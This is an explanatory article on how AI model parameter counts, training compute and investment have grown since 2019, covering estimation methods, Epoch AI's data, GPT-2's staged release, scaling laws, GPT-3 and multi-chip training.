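# The growth of AI models since 2019 in parameters, computing power and funding, and its use in arguments about safety

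## What parameter counts, training compute and investment figures measure

An AI model is a large mathematical function that gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Models have been growing for decades, but the growth since 2019 has been unusually fast. In 2019 only a handful had more than one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. As of December 2026, nobody keeps a complete list of the models above that size, and *Kimi K3* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes one with 2.8 trillion. The computing power used to train the leading models has grown roughly four- to fivefold a year, and the cost of training them has more than doubled each year. Governments have written some of these figures into law, and researchers, companies and campaigners cite them when they argue that AI is becoming more dangerous.

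Figures in this debate usually describe a model's size, the computation used to train it, or a sum of money. These are different measures, although people often treat them as interchangeable because all three have risen together. A large model can cost less to train than a small one, and many of the sums reported in the news are not tied to any particular model.

### Parameters

Most of the models in question are language models, which process text as tokens, each a word or a fragment of a word. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. A typical layer multiplies every input number by a separate parameter for every output number, then adds up the results, so a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 4.2 million parameters. A model's parameter count is the total across all its layers. *Estimation*, part of the documentation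 for the research group Epoch AI's database of AI models, works through the count for the Transformer, the 2017 design from which today's language models descend. It calculates 210 million parameters, while the Transformer's designers reported 213 million.

Training sets the values of a model's parameters. At the start they are random and the model's output is noise. The training program gives the model a passage of text, has it predict each next token, and measures the error. It then works backwards through the layers to find whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would have reduced the error, and adjusts it accordingly. After many billions of tokens the predictions become good. The parameter count is the same before and after training, so it does not indicate how long the model was trained.

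Models of very different sizes can take similar amounts of computation to train. The 2.7-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, was more than seven times as large as RoBERTa-Large, a 355-million-parameter model that Facebook released in 2019, but training the two took nearly the same amount of computation. OpenAI trained all eight sizes of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens each, while Facebook trained RoBERTa-Large on about 2 trillion, counting repeats.

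Model size became ambiguous with the spread of a design called mixture of experts. In a "dense" model, every token passes through every parameter. In a mixture of experts, many layers hold a set of alternative blocks of parameters, the experts, and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. Such a model has a total parameter count and a much smaller active count, which is the number of parameters used for any one token. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 trillion total parameters and 32 billion active ones for K2, a Moonshot AI model, so each token passes through about 3% of the model. GPT-3 at its largest is dense and has 175 billion parameters, so K2 is nearly six times larger by total parameters and less than a fifth of the size by active parameters. Both comparisons are correct, but the total count determines how much memory a computer needs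 to hold the model, while the active count determines how much arithmetic each token requires.

### Training compute

The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. Developers often don't publish this figure, so outsiders estimate it either from the model and its data or from the machines used to train it.

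The estimate from the model and its data works by counting operations. The reasoning in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* runs as follows. When a token passes forward through the model, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working backwards takes two further calculations of about the same size in each layer, one to find the corrections to the parameters and one to hand the error back to the layer before. That adds another 4 FLOP. So:

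training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For the largest GPT-3, the formula gives 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. It leaves out some of the arithmetic, mainly the step in which the model compares tokens with one another, but for models of GPT-3's generation that step usually took less than a tenth of the total. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, which uses broad data. With its 32 billion active parameters, the formula gives 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly ten times GPT-3. Using its total parameters instead would give 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about thirty times too much.

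The estimate from the machines requires no knowledge of the model:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. They spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and Epoch AI considers 30 to 50% typical for large training runs.

The best-known case is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 without disclosing how it had built it. The usual figures come from a leak. *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), an article in the paid newsletter SemiAnalysis, described the model using information from unnamed sources, and the details soon spread online. One online copy, *GPT-4 Tokens*, lists about 25,000 A100 chips, Nvidia's data-centre model of the time, running for 90 to 100 days at 32 to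 36% utilisation. An A100 has a peak speed of about 312 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers use for such runs. For 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds, at one-third utilisation, the estimate is 25,000 × 312 trillion × 8.2 million × 1/3, or about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The ends of the leaked ranges give 1.9 and 2.4 × 10^25.

That narrow range reflects the arithmetic, and the larger doubt is whether the leak was accurate. Two other publications give matching figures for GPT-4, but both draw on Epoch AI's database, whose own estimate rests on secondhand reporting, so they are not independent confirmation. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) uses 57 million chip-hours, which is exactly 25,000 chips running for 95 days, and Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, uses a duration of 90 to 100 days.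 Estimating the compute by counting operations also relies on secondhand claims. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) relays the claim that GPT-4 has 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, uses two of them at a time, and trained on about 13 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to 1.7 × 10^25 operations. The leak is at least consistent with itself, which a careless invention might not have been.

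A fairer test of the two methods needs a developer that published the inputs for both. Meta did so for Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023, and Epoch AI estimated its training compute both ways. Counting operations gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP (6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion tokens). Counting hardware time gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, from 1.72 million A100-hours at 40% utilisation. The two estimates differ by about 9%.

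The hardware method can be badly wrong when less information is available. MedBERT's developers reported training their medical language model for a week on one chip but did not give the number format, and that omission alone leaves a fourfold uncertainty. Utilisation also varies more than the usual assumption allows. The Information reported from an internal memo that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was using about 11% of the computing capacity of its roughly 500,000 Nvidia chips. If a training run had that utilisation, an outsider who assumed 33% would overstate its compute threefold. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations whenever it has enough information.

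Both methods cover only the run that produced the finished model and leave out failed attempts, experiments and tests. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as its final run. Development compute can also rise while the compute for the final run falls. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, but probably more for its development overall.

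### When the developer publishes almost nothing

When Epoch AI has neither a token count nor a chip count for a model, it estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose training compute it knows, and reads off the compute that matches the undocumented model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is based only on the model's benchmark scores.

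Epoch AI tested this method by hiding the true training compute of models for which it was known and estimating it from scores alone. On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2. The largest error among the named cases was for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model trained on 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which was estimated at 4.6 × 10^24. The estimates are imprecise partly because scores change slowly with compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Epoch AI found that accuracy rises about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute, so a model that scores four points better than its compute would predict looks like one trained with about twice as much.

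The method also assumes that a unit of compute yields about the same performance in the unknown model as in the known ones. Training techniques improve, so a later model can reach a given score with less compute. Epoch AI declined to use the method for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. It also does not use it for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and so score higher than their training compute alone would suggest. Because the estimates are derived from scores, plotting scores against them will show a neat relationship that comes from the method itself. Epoch AI tells users to filter out these estimates before doing such an analysis.

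Each record in the database has an uncertainty label. "Confident" means 90% confidence that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the recorded one, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 30. A single label covers training compute, parameters and training data size, and reflects the least certain of the three. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate. Taken literally, this label puts GPT-4's training compute anywhere from about 7 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, a far wider range than the leaked numbers suggest.

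Epoch AI also sorts its models into categories, and many published trends apply to only one of them. It calls a model notable if it set a record on a recognised benchmark, had over a million monthly users, cost more than a million dollars to train, gathered enough academic citations, or mattered historically. The citation threshold is 5,000 in *Inclusion*, Epoch AI's page of criteria, and 1,000 in its overview of the database. Frontier models are those that were among the five with the most training compute when they were released. As recently as September 2025, Epoch AI used the top ten, according to its *Data on AI Models*. Large-scale models are those trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3 passed that threshold in 2020, when few other models could. Because the threshold is fixed, the category fills with models far from the frontier as computing gets cheaper.

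The records behind all of these trends are incomplete. Epoch AI has a parameter count for 64% of the 3,731 models in the database, a training compute figure for 38% and a training cost for 6%.

### Money

Estimates of GPT-4's training cost differ by a factor of twenty, depending on what they count. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for the run cost about $800 million to buy. They also calculate an amortised cost of $40 million, which counts only electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run, since the chips remained in use afterwards. They assume that chips lose about 28% of their value a year, because newer ones do more for the same price. The leaked text gives a third figure, $63 million, which is roughly what the chip-hours would have cost to rent at a dollar each. Rental prices include the owner's profit margin, and in Cottier and colleagues' data they produce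 estimates about twice as high as amortised ones on average.

None of these figures includes staff costs. When Cottier and colleagues added research staff and the compute for experiments to their estimates for four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, staff made up 29–49% of the total cost and energy only 2–6%.

A quoted training cost may therefore refer to either the amortised cost or the price of the hardware. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2024 that developers would spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year. Cottier and colleagues took him to mean amortised cost, which would make the run far more expensive than GPT-4's. If he meant the price of the hardware, the run would be about the size of GPT-4's.

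Investment figures are broader still, because a funding round or a company's yearly spending on data centres pays for chips that will train many models and for chips that will only answer users' requests. Patel and Wong argued in 2023 that serving users of large models already cost several times as much as training the models. A rise in investment is good evidence that companies expect AI to be used a great deal, but weaker evidence about the size of the next model.

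### From yearly growth to doubling time

Some sources report growth as a yearly factor and others as a doubling time. The conversion is:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At 5× a year, the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 ÷ 1.609, or 5.2 months. Small differences in the yearly factor compound over time, as the last column below shows.

| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
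|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 32× |
| 2.4× (amortised training cost, Cottier and colleagues) | 9.5 months | 80× |
| 4.4× (training compute of notable models, Epoch AI) | 5.6 months | 1,650× |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 3,125× |

Published doubling times are often rounded. *Data on AI Models* describes the trend of 4.4× a year as a doubling "roughly every six months". Doubling exactly every six months is 4× a year, which gives growth of about 1,000× over five years, compared with 1,650× at 4.4× a year. The same page gives cost growth as 2.4× a year with a doubling time of eight months, but 2.4× a year implies a doubling time of nine and a half months. Where a source gives both figures, the yearly factor is safer to calculate with.

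The hardware formula also helps to explain why compute has grown faster than cost. Epoch AI found that, for the leading models since 2018, chips became about 1.4 times faster each year, developers used about 1.7 times as many of them, and training runs lasted about 1.5 times as long. Together, these multiply to 3.6× a year, a little less than the 4.2× Epoch AI found by measuring compute directly, because the records for each term have different gaps. Using more chips for longer costs more money, and those two terms alone multiply to 2.6× a year, close to the 2.4× growth in cost. Faster chips account for most of the remaining growth in compute. The two studies cover different sets of models, so the match is only approximate.

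### What it means to release a model

Counts of models also depend on what is considered a release. Some developers let anyone download a model's parameters, also called its weights. These models are called open-weight, though their licences may forbid commercial or other uses. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model, or offer only their own app or website. The public knows of some models only from an announcement or a paper. Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth while it was still in training, and Epoch AI included it in its data with a preliminary compute estimate. A model can also be available in several ways at once, as with K2, which the Kimi team offered as downloadable weights, through an API and in its own app.

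Anyone can count the parameters of a model whose weights are public. If a model is available only through an API, outsiders have to rely on the developer to disclose the count, which developers often don't do.

It also determines who holds the parameters, which matters for both safety and security, two terms that people often confuse. Safety concerns harm from a model's own behaviour or from how people use it, while security concerns attacks that use a model or target it, for example by stealing its parameters.

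## 2018 and 2019: the first models above one billion parameters

In May 2018, nine months before it announced a language model with more than a billion parameters, OpenAI published *AI and compute*, an analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of the computation used to train 15 well-known AI systems. The earliest was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and among the latest was AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. Over that span, the computation used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. It would have grown about sevenfold under Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, preserved the post's original figures, which were a doubling every 3.5 months, against 18 months for Moore's law.

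Amodei and Hernandez counted operations where they could and otherwise estimated compute from the hardware. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, and an error of that size matters little in a 300,000-fold rise. The choice of systems matters more. They picked well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time, so the trend describes the projects that used the most compute, not the field as a whole. Their appendix lists important results that needed very little, such as the Transformer, which took about 0.09 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is roughly 10^20 operations). That is about a twenty-thousandth of what their figures imply for AlphaGo Zero.

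Chips had become faster, but most of the growth came from researchers using more of them at once and being willing to pay for it. Even so, OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars. The world was spending about a trillion dollars a year on hardware, so the trend seemed able to continue for several more years.

OpenAI wrote in the post that more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance in many areas, so it was "worth preparing for the implications of systems far outside today's capabilities". It called for work on safety and malicious use to begin at once. The argument requires only a reasonable chance that the growth in compute will continue, but it also requires compute to turn into capability at a fairly steady rate. In a reply, AI Impacts cautioned against reading the data too quickly as evidence that dramatically more capable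 systems were coming soon, giving the example of drug research, where spending has grown exponentially while progress has only been steady.

### The 3.4-month doubling did not last

Growth in compute fell below this trend almost as soon as OpenAI published it. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reports a finding by Alex Lyzhov that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Doubling every 3.4 months would have produced a more than 500-fold increase over the 31 months between the two models.

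Sevilla and colleagues gathered 123 systems and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. They think OpenAI's analysis had mixed two groups of systems. Most models followed a steady trend, but in late 2015 a few large companies began training systems with 10 to 100 times more compute. A single line through both groups climbs steeply because it includes the jump between them. Within the large-scale group, compute doubled only about every ten months. The researchers drew the boundary between the groups by intuition and justified it afterwards, and they say they are not confident in it.

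Epoch AI revisited the question in 2024 with three times as much data and preferred to describe a single frontier, whose growth in compute slowed around 2018 to about 4.2× a year. It left out AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, which used most of their compute to simulate games for training data. Including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the computing power already available, so researchers could scale up quickly until they reached about 10^22 FLOP, after which they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips.

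These accounts disagree about what happened around 2018, but in both, the 3.4-month doubling time was a poor guide to the following years. OpenAI's broader claim held up better, since compute kept growing about fourfold a year.

### GPT-2, Megatron-LM and T5

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model was a Transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor GPT. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Without training for these tasks, GPT-2 could answer questions, summarise and translate to some degree, though much less well than specialised systems. It could also continue a passage written by a person. On familiar subjects, about half of its attempts were reasonable, and its mistakes included describing fires burning under water. OpenAI expected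 further gains from more compute and data.

That summer Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for this work, trained a larger model of the GPT-2 design, with 8.3 billion parameters, on 512 of its V100 chips (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019, *Megatron-LM*). The main obstacle was memory. During training a computer must store each parameter, its latest correction, and two running averages that smooth the corrections. At four bytes each, these take up about 130 gigabytes for 8.3 billion parameters, and a V100 has 32 gigabytes. The largest model the team tested on one chip had 1.2 billion parameters.

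They solved this by splitting the tables of parameters in each layer across eight chips. Each chip multiplies the input by its share of the table, and the chips then combine their partial results, twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. Sixty-four groups of eight chips worked on different passages of text at the same time. Communication and other overheads made the chips about a quarter slower than they would have been working alone. The run covered about 157 billion tokens, including repeats, and an estimate based on counting operations puts its compute at about 8 × 10^21 FLOP. That is a twentieth of the figure for AlphaGo Zero two years earlier. The language models of 2019 set records for parameters but used far less compute than the largest game-playing systems.

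Larger versions of the Nvidia model predicted text better, as measured by perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means roughly that predicting each word is as uncertain as picking from 10 equally likely words, so lower is better. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell from 19.3 at 355 million parameters to 12.8 at 2.5 billion and 10.8 at 8.3 billion. All three versions were trained on the same number of tokens, so the largest used about 23 times as much compute as the smallest, and these results don't separate the effect of size from that of compute.

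Other researchers had found that BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, performed worse when they enlarged it beyond about 336 million parameters. Shoeybi and colleagues got steady improvement up to 3.9 billion parameters only after changing the order of two steps inside each layer. They published their code and training pipeline, so that anyone with enough chips could train a similar model.

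Google's T5 followed in October. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, trained models of up to 11 billion parameters on parts of Google's TPU pods, machines that each link 1,024 of the company's own AI chips. T5 treats every task as turning one text into another. To translate a sentence, for example, it receives an instruction followed by the sentence and produces the translation. The team released the models, the code and the training data, about 750 gigabytes of filtered English web text, because a model already trained on a great deal of text is most useful to people who have little data of their own.

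### How OpenAI released GPT-2

OpenAI had taken a different approach with the smaller GPT-2. In February 2019 it withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and released only the smallest of four versions, with a program for generating text from it. That version has 124 million parameters, although OpenAI at first said 117 million. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. It knew that other groups could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss what to publish. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

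In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each. MIT Technology Review described this as a change from OpenAI's original position of withholding the model. OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version and gave the two larger ones to selected partners in AI and security research. It judged that the 355-million-parameter version carried more risk than the smallest but much less than the full model, and that many others could already train something similar. It also published about 250,000 samples of text from each size to help researchers build tools to detect machine-written text.

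OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version in August with a standard legal agreement for sharing models between organisations. By then, it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It also reported its partners' first results. In a Cornell University study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 articles from the model's output, as a disinformation operation might, so the result partly reflects human selection.

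Detection was also harder than OpenAI had hoped. It thought a usable detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, and the existing methods reached the low to mid 90s. If 10,000 of a million posts on a website were machine-written, a detector that was right 95% of the time on both kinds would catch 9,500 of them but also flag 49,500 posts written by people, so about five out of six of the posts it flagged would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only 990.

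OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November. Readers in Cornell's survey had given its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. Each step roughly doubled the number of parameters, but the last added less than a third as much credibility as the one before, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for the release. The survey measured how convincing the text was, but not how much cheaper the model would make it to produce propaganda in bulk or how well it could be adapted to a particular cause. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied adaptation by training GPT-2 further on extremist writing, and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism.

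OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. This is weak evidence about whether the February decision was right. Misuse might have been rare because the fears were exaggerated, or because the best version was not yet available.

Critics had objected from the start. According to VentureBeat, some said that withholding the code harmed scientists who could not afford to reproduce the model, and others called it a publicity stunt. The first complaint was well founded, since only OpenAI's chosen partners could examine the unreleased versions. The second is harder to settle, because OpenAI would have attracted attention whether or not its concern was sincere. Its conduct over the following months counts somewhat against the charge, since it published findings that strengthened its critics' case, including the replications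 and the lack of observed misuse, and eventually released the model.

The delay had mixed effects. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, the latter with the University of Washington, held back their own larger models in a similar way. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a review of release methods, notes that some still recommend releasing models in stages. But T5, with seven times as many parameters as GPT-2, was already available, and OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger models since August. It said it completed the plan partly to give future developers a full example of a staged release. T5 was not a direct substitute for GPT-2, because Google designed it for tasks such as translation and summarising, while OpenAI trained GPT-2 to continue any text. Still, once anyone could download larger models, holding back the last version of GPT-2 offered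 much less protection.

### Microsoft's investment

In July 2019, between the second and third stages of the GPT-2 release, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, which had given up its purely nonprofit structure in March. OpenAI (2019) said the money would support its work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. The two companies would build a computing platform that could "scale to AGI", and Microsoft would become OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Bass (2019) reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI would train and run its software on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for commercial products.

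Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that the company had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and that it would do so to pay for its work on AGI. Fortune pointed out that some of the investment might return to Microsoft as payment for cloud services. The investment had to cover years of research, but it was more than a hundred times what OpenAI had estimated in 2018 for the hardware behind the largest training runs. OpenAI had also predicted in 2018 that companies would buy far more chips if the economic incentive was strong enough.

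### What researchers believed about size and danger

By the end of 2019 the developers of these models largely agreed that bigger ones worked better. Shoeybi and colleagues called larger language models "dramatically more useful", and Raffel and colleagues wrote that training a larger model on more data was often enough to improve performance. They had results from models of several sizes on many tests, but no general formula for how much a given increase would improve performance. OpenAI's researchers published one in 2020, shortly before GPT-3.

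There was much less evidence that bigger models were more dangerous. OpenAI believed they were, and for that reason released the GPT-2 models from smallest to largest. It expected machine-written text to become harder to detect as models grew, and misuse to become more likely as their output became more reliable. Its survey and detection tests supported part of this, but they covered only deceptive text from one family of models. Google released its 11-billion-parameter model in full, so it evidently did not treat parameter count as a reason to hold a model back. OpenAI had also begun to consider what other developers had already released, as well as the size of its own model, and by November those releases were an argument for releasing the largest GPT-2 model.

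## 2020 and 2021: scaling laws, the A100 chip and the race to larger models

In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published a formula relating a language model's errors to its size, its training data and its training compute. They concluded that most extra compute should go into larger models. Four months later OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2.

### The scaling laws

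Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with as few as 768 and as many as 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They measured each model's loss on text it had not seen. The loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Perplexity, the measure Nvidia's team used in 2019, is e raised to the power of the loss.

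When only one ingredient was scarce, the loss followed a power law in that ingredient:

loss ≈ (8.8 × 10^13 ÷ parameters)^0.076

loss ≈ (5.4 × 10^13 ÷ training tokens)^0.095

loss ≈ (3.1 × 10^8 ÷ training compute in petaflop/s-days)^0.050

The large constants depend on the text and on how it is split into tokens, while the exponents give the rate of improvement. For a budget of 364 petaflop/s-days, a tenth of what GPT-3 needed, the third formula gives a loss of 1.98, or a perplexity of 7.2. At GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the loss is 1.76 and the perplexity 5.8. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 11%, because 10^−0.05 is 0.89, so halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

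The returns diminish steeply but predictably. The compute trend held over a hundred-million-fold range, and details such as the number of layers made little difference as long as the total number of parameters stayed the same.

The advice to build larger models came from a further formula, for a model that is still training:

loss ≈ (6.5 × 10^13 ÷ parameters)^0.077 + (2,100 ÷ training steps)^0.76

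A step is one adjustment of all the parameters. The first term is the error that remains however long the model trains, and the second is the penalty for stopping early. Ten times as many parameters remove only 16% of the first term, while ten times as many steps remove 83% of the second, so further steps soon achieve little. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a developer should stop when the penalty is about a tenth of the first term and use the remaining compute for a larger model. For each tenfold increase in compute, that means a model about 5.4 times as large, trained on only about 1.9 times as much text.

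Researchers at the time usually trained until the loss was within about 2% of its final value. By this calculation, a model 2.7 times larger that stopped training when its loss was within 10% of its final value would reach the same loss with 65% less compute.

"Big models may be more important than big data", Kaplan and colleagues wrote. The exponents in their formulas seem to suggest the opposite, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, since the one for data is larger than the one for parameters. But the data formula describes a model trained repeatedly on a limited text until it stops improving. A developer short of compute rather than text has to divide a fixed number of operations between model size and training tokens, and for the same number of tokens a larger model reaches a lower loss. In 2022 DeepMind's researchers found that Kaplan's advice gave too little weight to data.

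The researchers had no theory to explain the laws and knew the laws had to fail at some point, because text can't be predicted perfectly. They estimated that their formulas would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. They thought that point was still many orders of magnitude away. Four months later, GPT-3 used about a third of that compute.

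### GPT-3

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, extended the test to 175 billion parameters, ten times the size of the largest earlier dense model, Microsoft's Turing-NLG (17 billion). The loss stayed close to a power law as compute grew by another factor of about 100.

OpenAI mainly wanted to know what the lower loss would let the model do. Until then, developers usually had to train a language model further on thousands of labelled examples for it to do a particular task well. OpenAI instead put an instruction and typically 10 to 100 worked examples into the model's input and asked for the next answer, without changing the parameters. GPT-3 answered 71.2% of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA correctly this way. The best earlier system, which had trained on the task and could look things up in 21 million documents, scored 68.0%. On LAMBADA,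 where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 86.4% against an earlier best of 68.0%.

It did worse on other tests. On Natural Questions it scored 29.9%, compared with 44.5% for the look-up system, and it struggled to judge whether one statement follows from another. The training text contained parts of some tests because a bug had undermined OpenAI's attempt to filter them out. The researchers found that this had little effect on most scores, and they flagged or left out the scores they doubted.

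Still, larger models gained more from examples, so the largest model was more than a better version of the small ones. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report, says participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from scaling up the model and its data. Several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3. One participant compared such projects to particle accelerators, which also need large teams with many kinds of expertise.

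### Splitting a model across chips

GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. The first version of Nvidia's A100, the most advanced chip of 2020, had 40 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's server with eight A100s had 320 gigabytes, according to AIwire (2020), so even the server could not hold all the parameters.

Training needs several times more memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, the same as Nvidia's 2019 model, GPT-3 takes 2.8 terabytes. That would fill 70 A100s, or 88 of the older V100s, before storing intermediate results. Training would also be slow on one chip. A single V100 running at its peak of 125 trillion operations per second would take 80 years to do the computation for training GPT-3.

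Developers had three main techniques for dealing with this, and large training runs combine them.

Data parallelism speeds up training. As in Nvidia's 2019 run, copies of the model process different passages of text, and the program averages their corrections so that the copies stay identical. Once the passages in one step give a good estimate of the right correction, adding more barely reduces the number of steps the run needs. GPT-3 processed 3.2 million tokens per step, so its 300 billion tokens took about 94,000 steps.

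Model parallelism divides one copy of a model among several chips, so that no chip has to hold all of it in memory. The method Nvidia used in 2019 splits the tables inside each layer. Another method places different layers on different chips, and each chip passes its results to the next. Most chips would sit idle if a batch of text moved through this chain whole, so engineers cut the batch into small pieces and feed them in one after another, which lets the chips work at the same time. OpenAI used both methods for GPT-3 and divided the model in a way that kept traffic between servers low.

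Mixed-precision training speeds up the arithmetic by doing most of the multiplication with 16-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 32-bit numbers and which recent chips process much faster. But a 16-bit number near 1 can change only in steps of about 0.001, and a typical correction is smaller than that, so rounding would erase it. The training program therefore keeps a 32-bit master copy of each parameter, adds the corrections to that copy, and makes a new 16-bit version for the next step. This mostly saves time, since the master copy and the running averages still take up memory. By the specifications in Techgage's *NVIDIA GTC 2020*, a V100's peak speed in the lower-precision arithmetic was 8 times its 32-bit speed, and an A100's was 16 times.

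### The A100 and Microsoft's supercomputer

Nvidia launched the A100 on 14 May 2020. It had 54 billion transistors, compared with 21 billion in the V100. Nvidia said it was up to 20 times faster than its predecessors, but that was a best case, and peak speed for AI training rose 2.5-fold. Nvidia was already selling almost $3 billion of data-centre chips a year, a little over a quarter of its sales, according to Fortune's *Nvidia introduces new graphics chips aimed at speeding A.I. apps* (2020).

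Five days later Microsoft announced a supercomputer built with OpenAI for OpenAI's use, the first visible result of its $1 billion investment. The Next Web's *Microsoft just built ‘one of the top five most powerful’ supercomputers* (2020) reported that it had 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 graphics chips. Microsoft ranked it among the five most powerful publicly disclosed machines, although it was not on the official Top500 list. According to Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Says It’s Built a Top-Five Supercomputer in the Cloud for AI*, it took only six months to design and install because Microsoft could draw on its existing cloud business and suppliers.

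Accounts of the period often present these events as a single sequence. *Exploring Advanced Methodologies in Security Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains the rise in billion-parameter models this way: Microsoft's investment in 2019, the A100, GPT-3, the spread of parallel and mixed-precision training in 2021, and then concern about security. The order of announcements is right, but the earlier events did not always cause the later ones. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s, in a cluster that Microsoft provided, so the A100 contributed nothing to it. Nvidia had also already split a model across chips in 2019. The A100 mattered for later models, such as GPT-4.

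### The race in size

Many models of similar size appeared about a year after GPT-3. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) list dense models of 100 billion parameters or more from AI21 Labs in Israel; Naver in South Korea; Baidu, Huawei and Inspur in China; and DeepMind, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Microsoft and Nvidia jointly built the largest, Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion parameters.

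Much of the credit for the race to larger models goes to the scaling laws. A developer could estimate the cost of a larger model and the loss it would reach before spending the money, and lower loss tended to bring better results on many tasks. Prestige also played a part, since a record-breaking model helped a company recruit researchers and advertise its other products.

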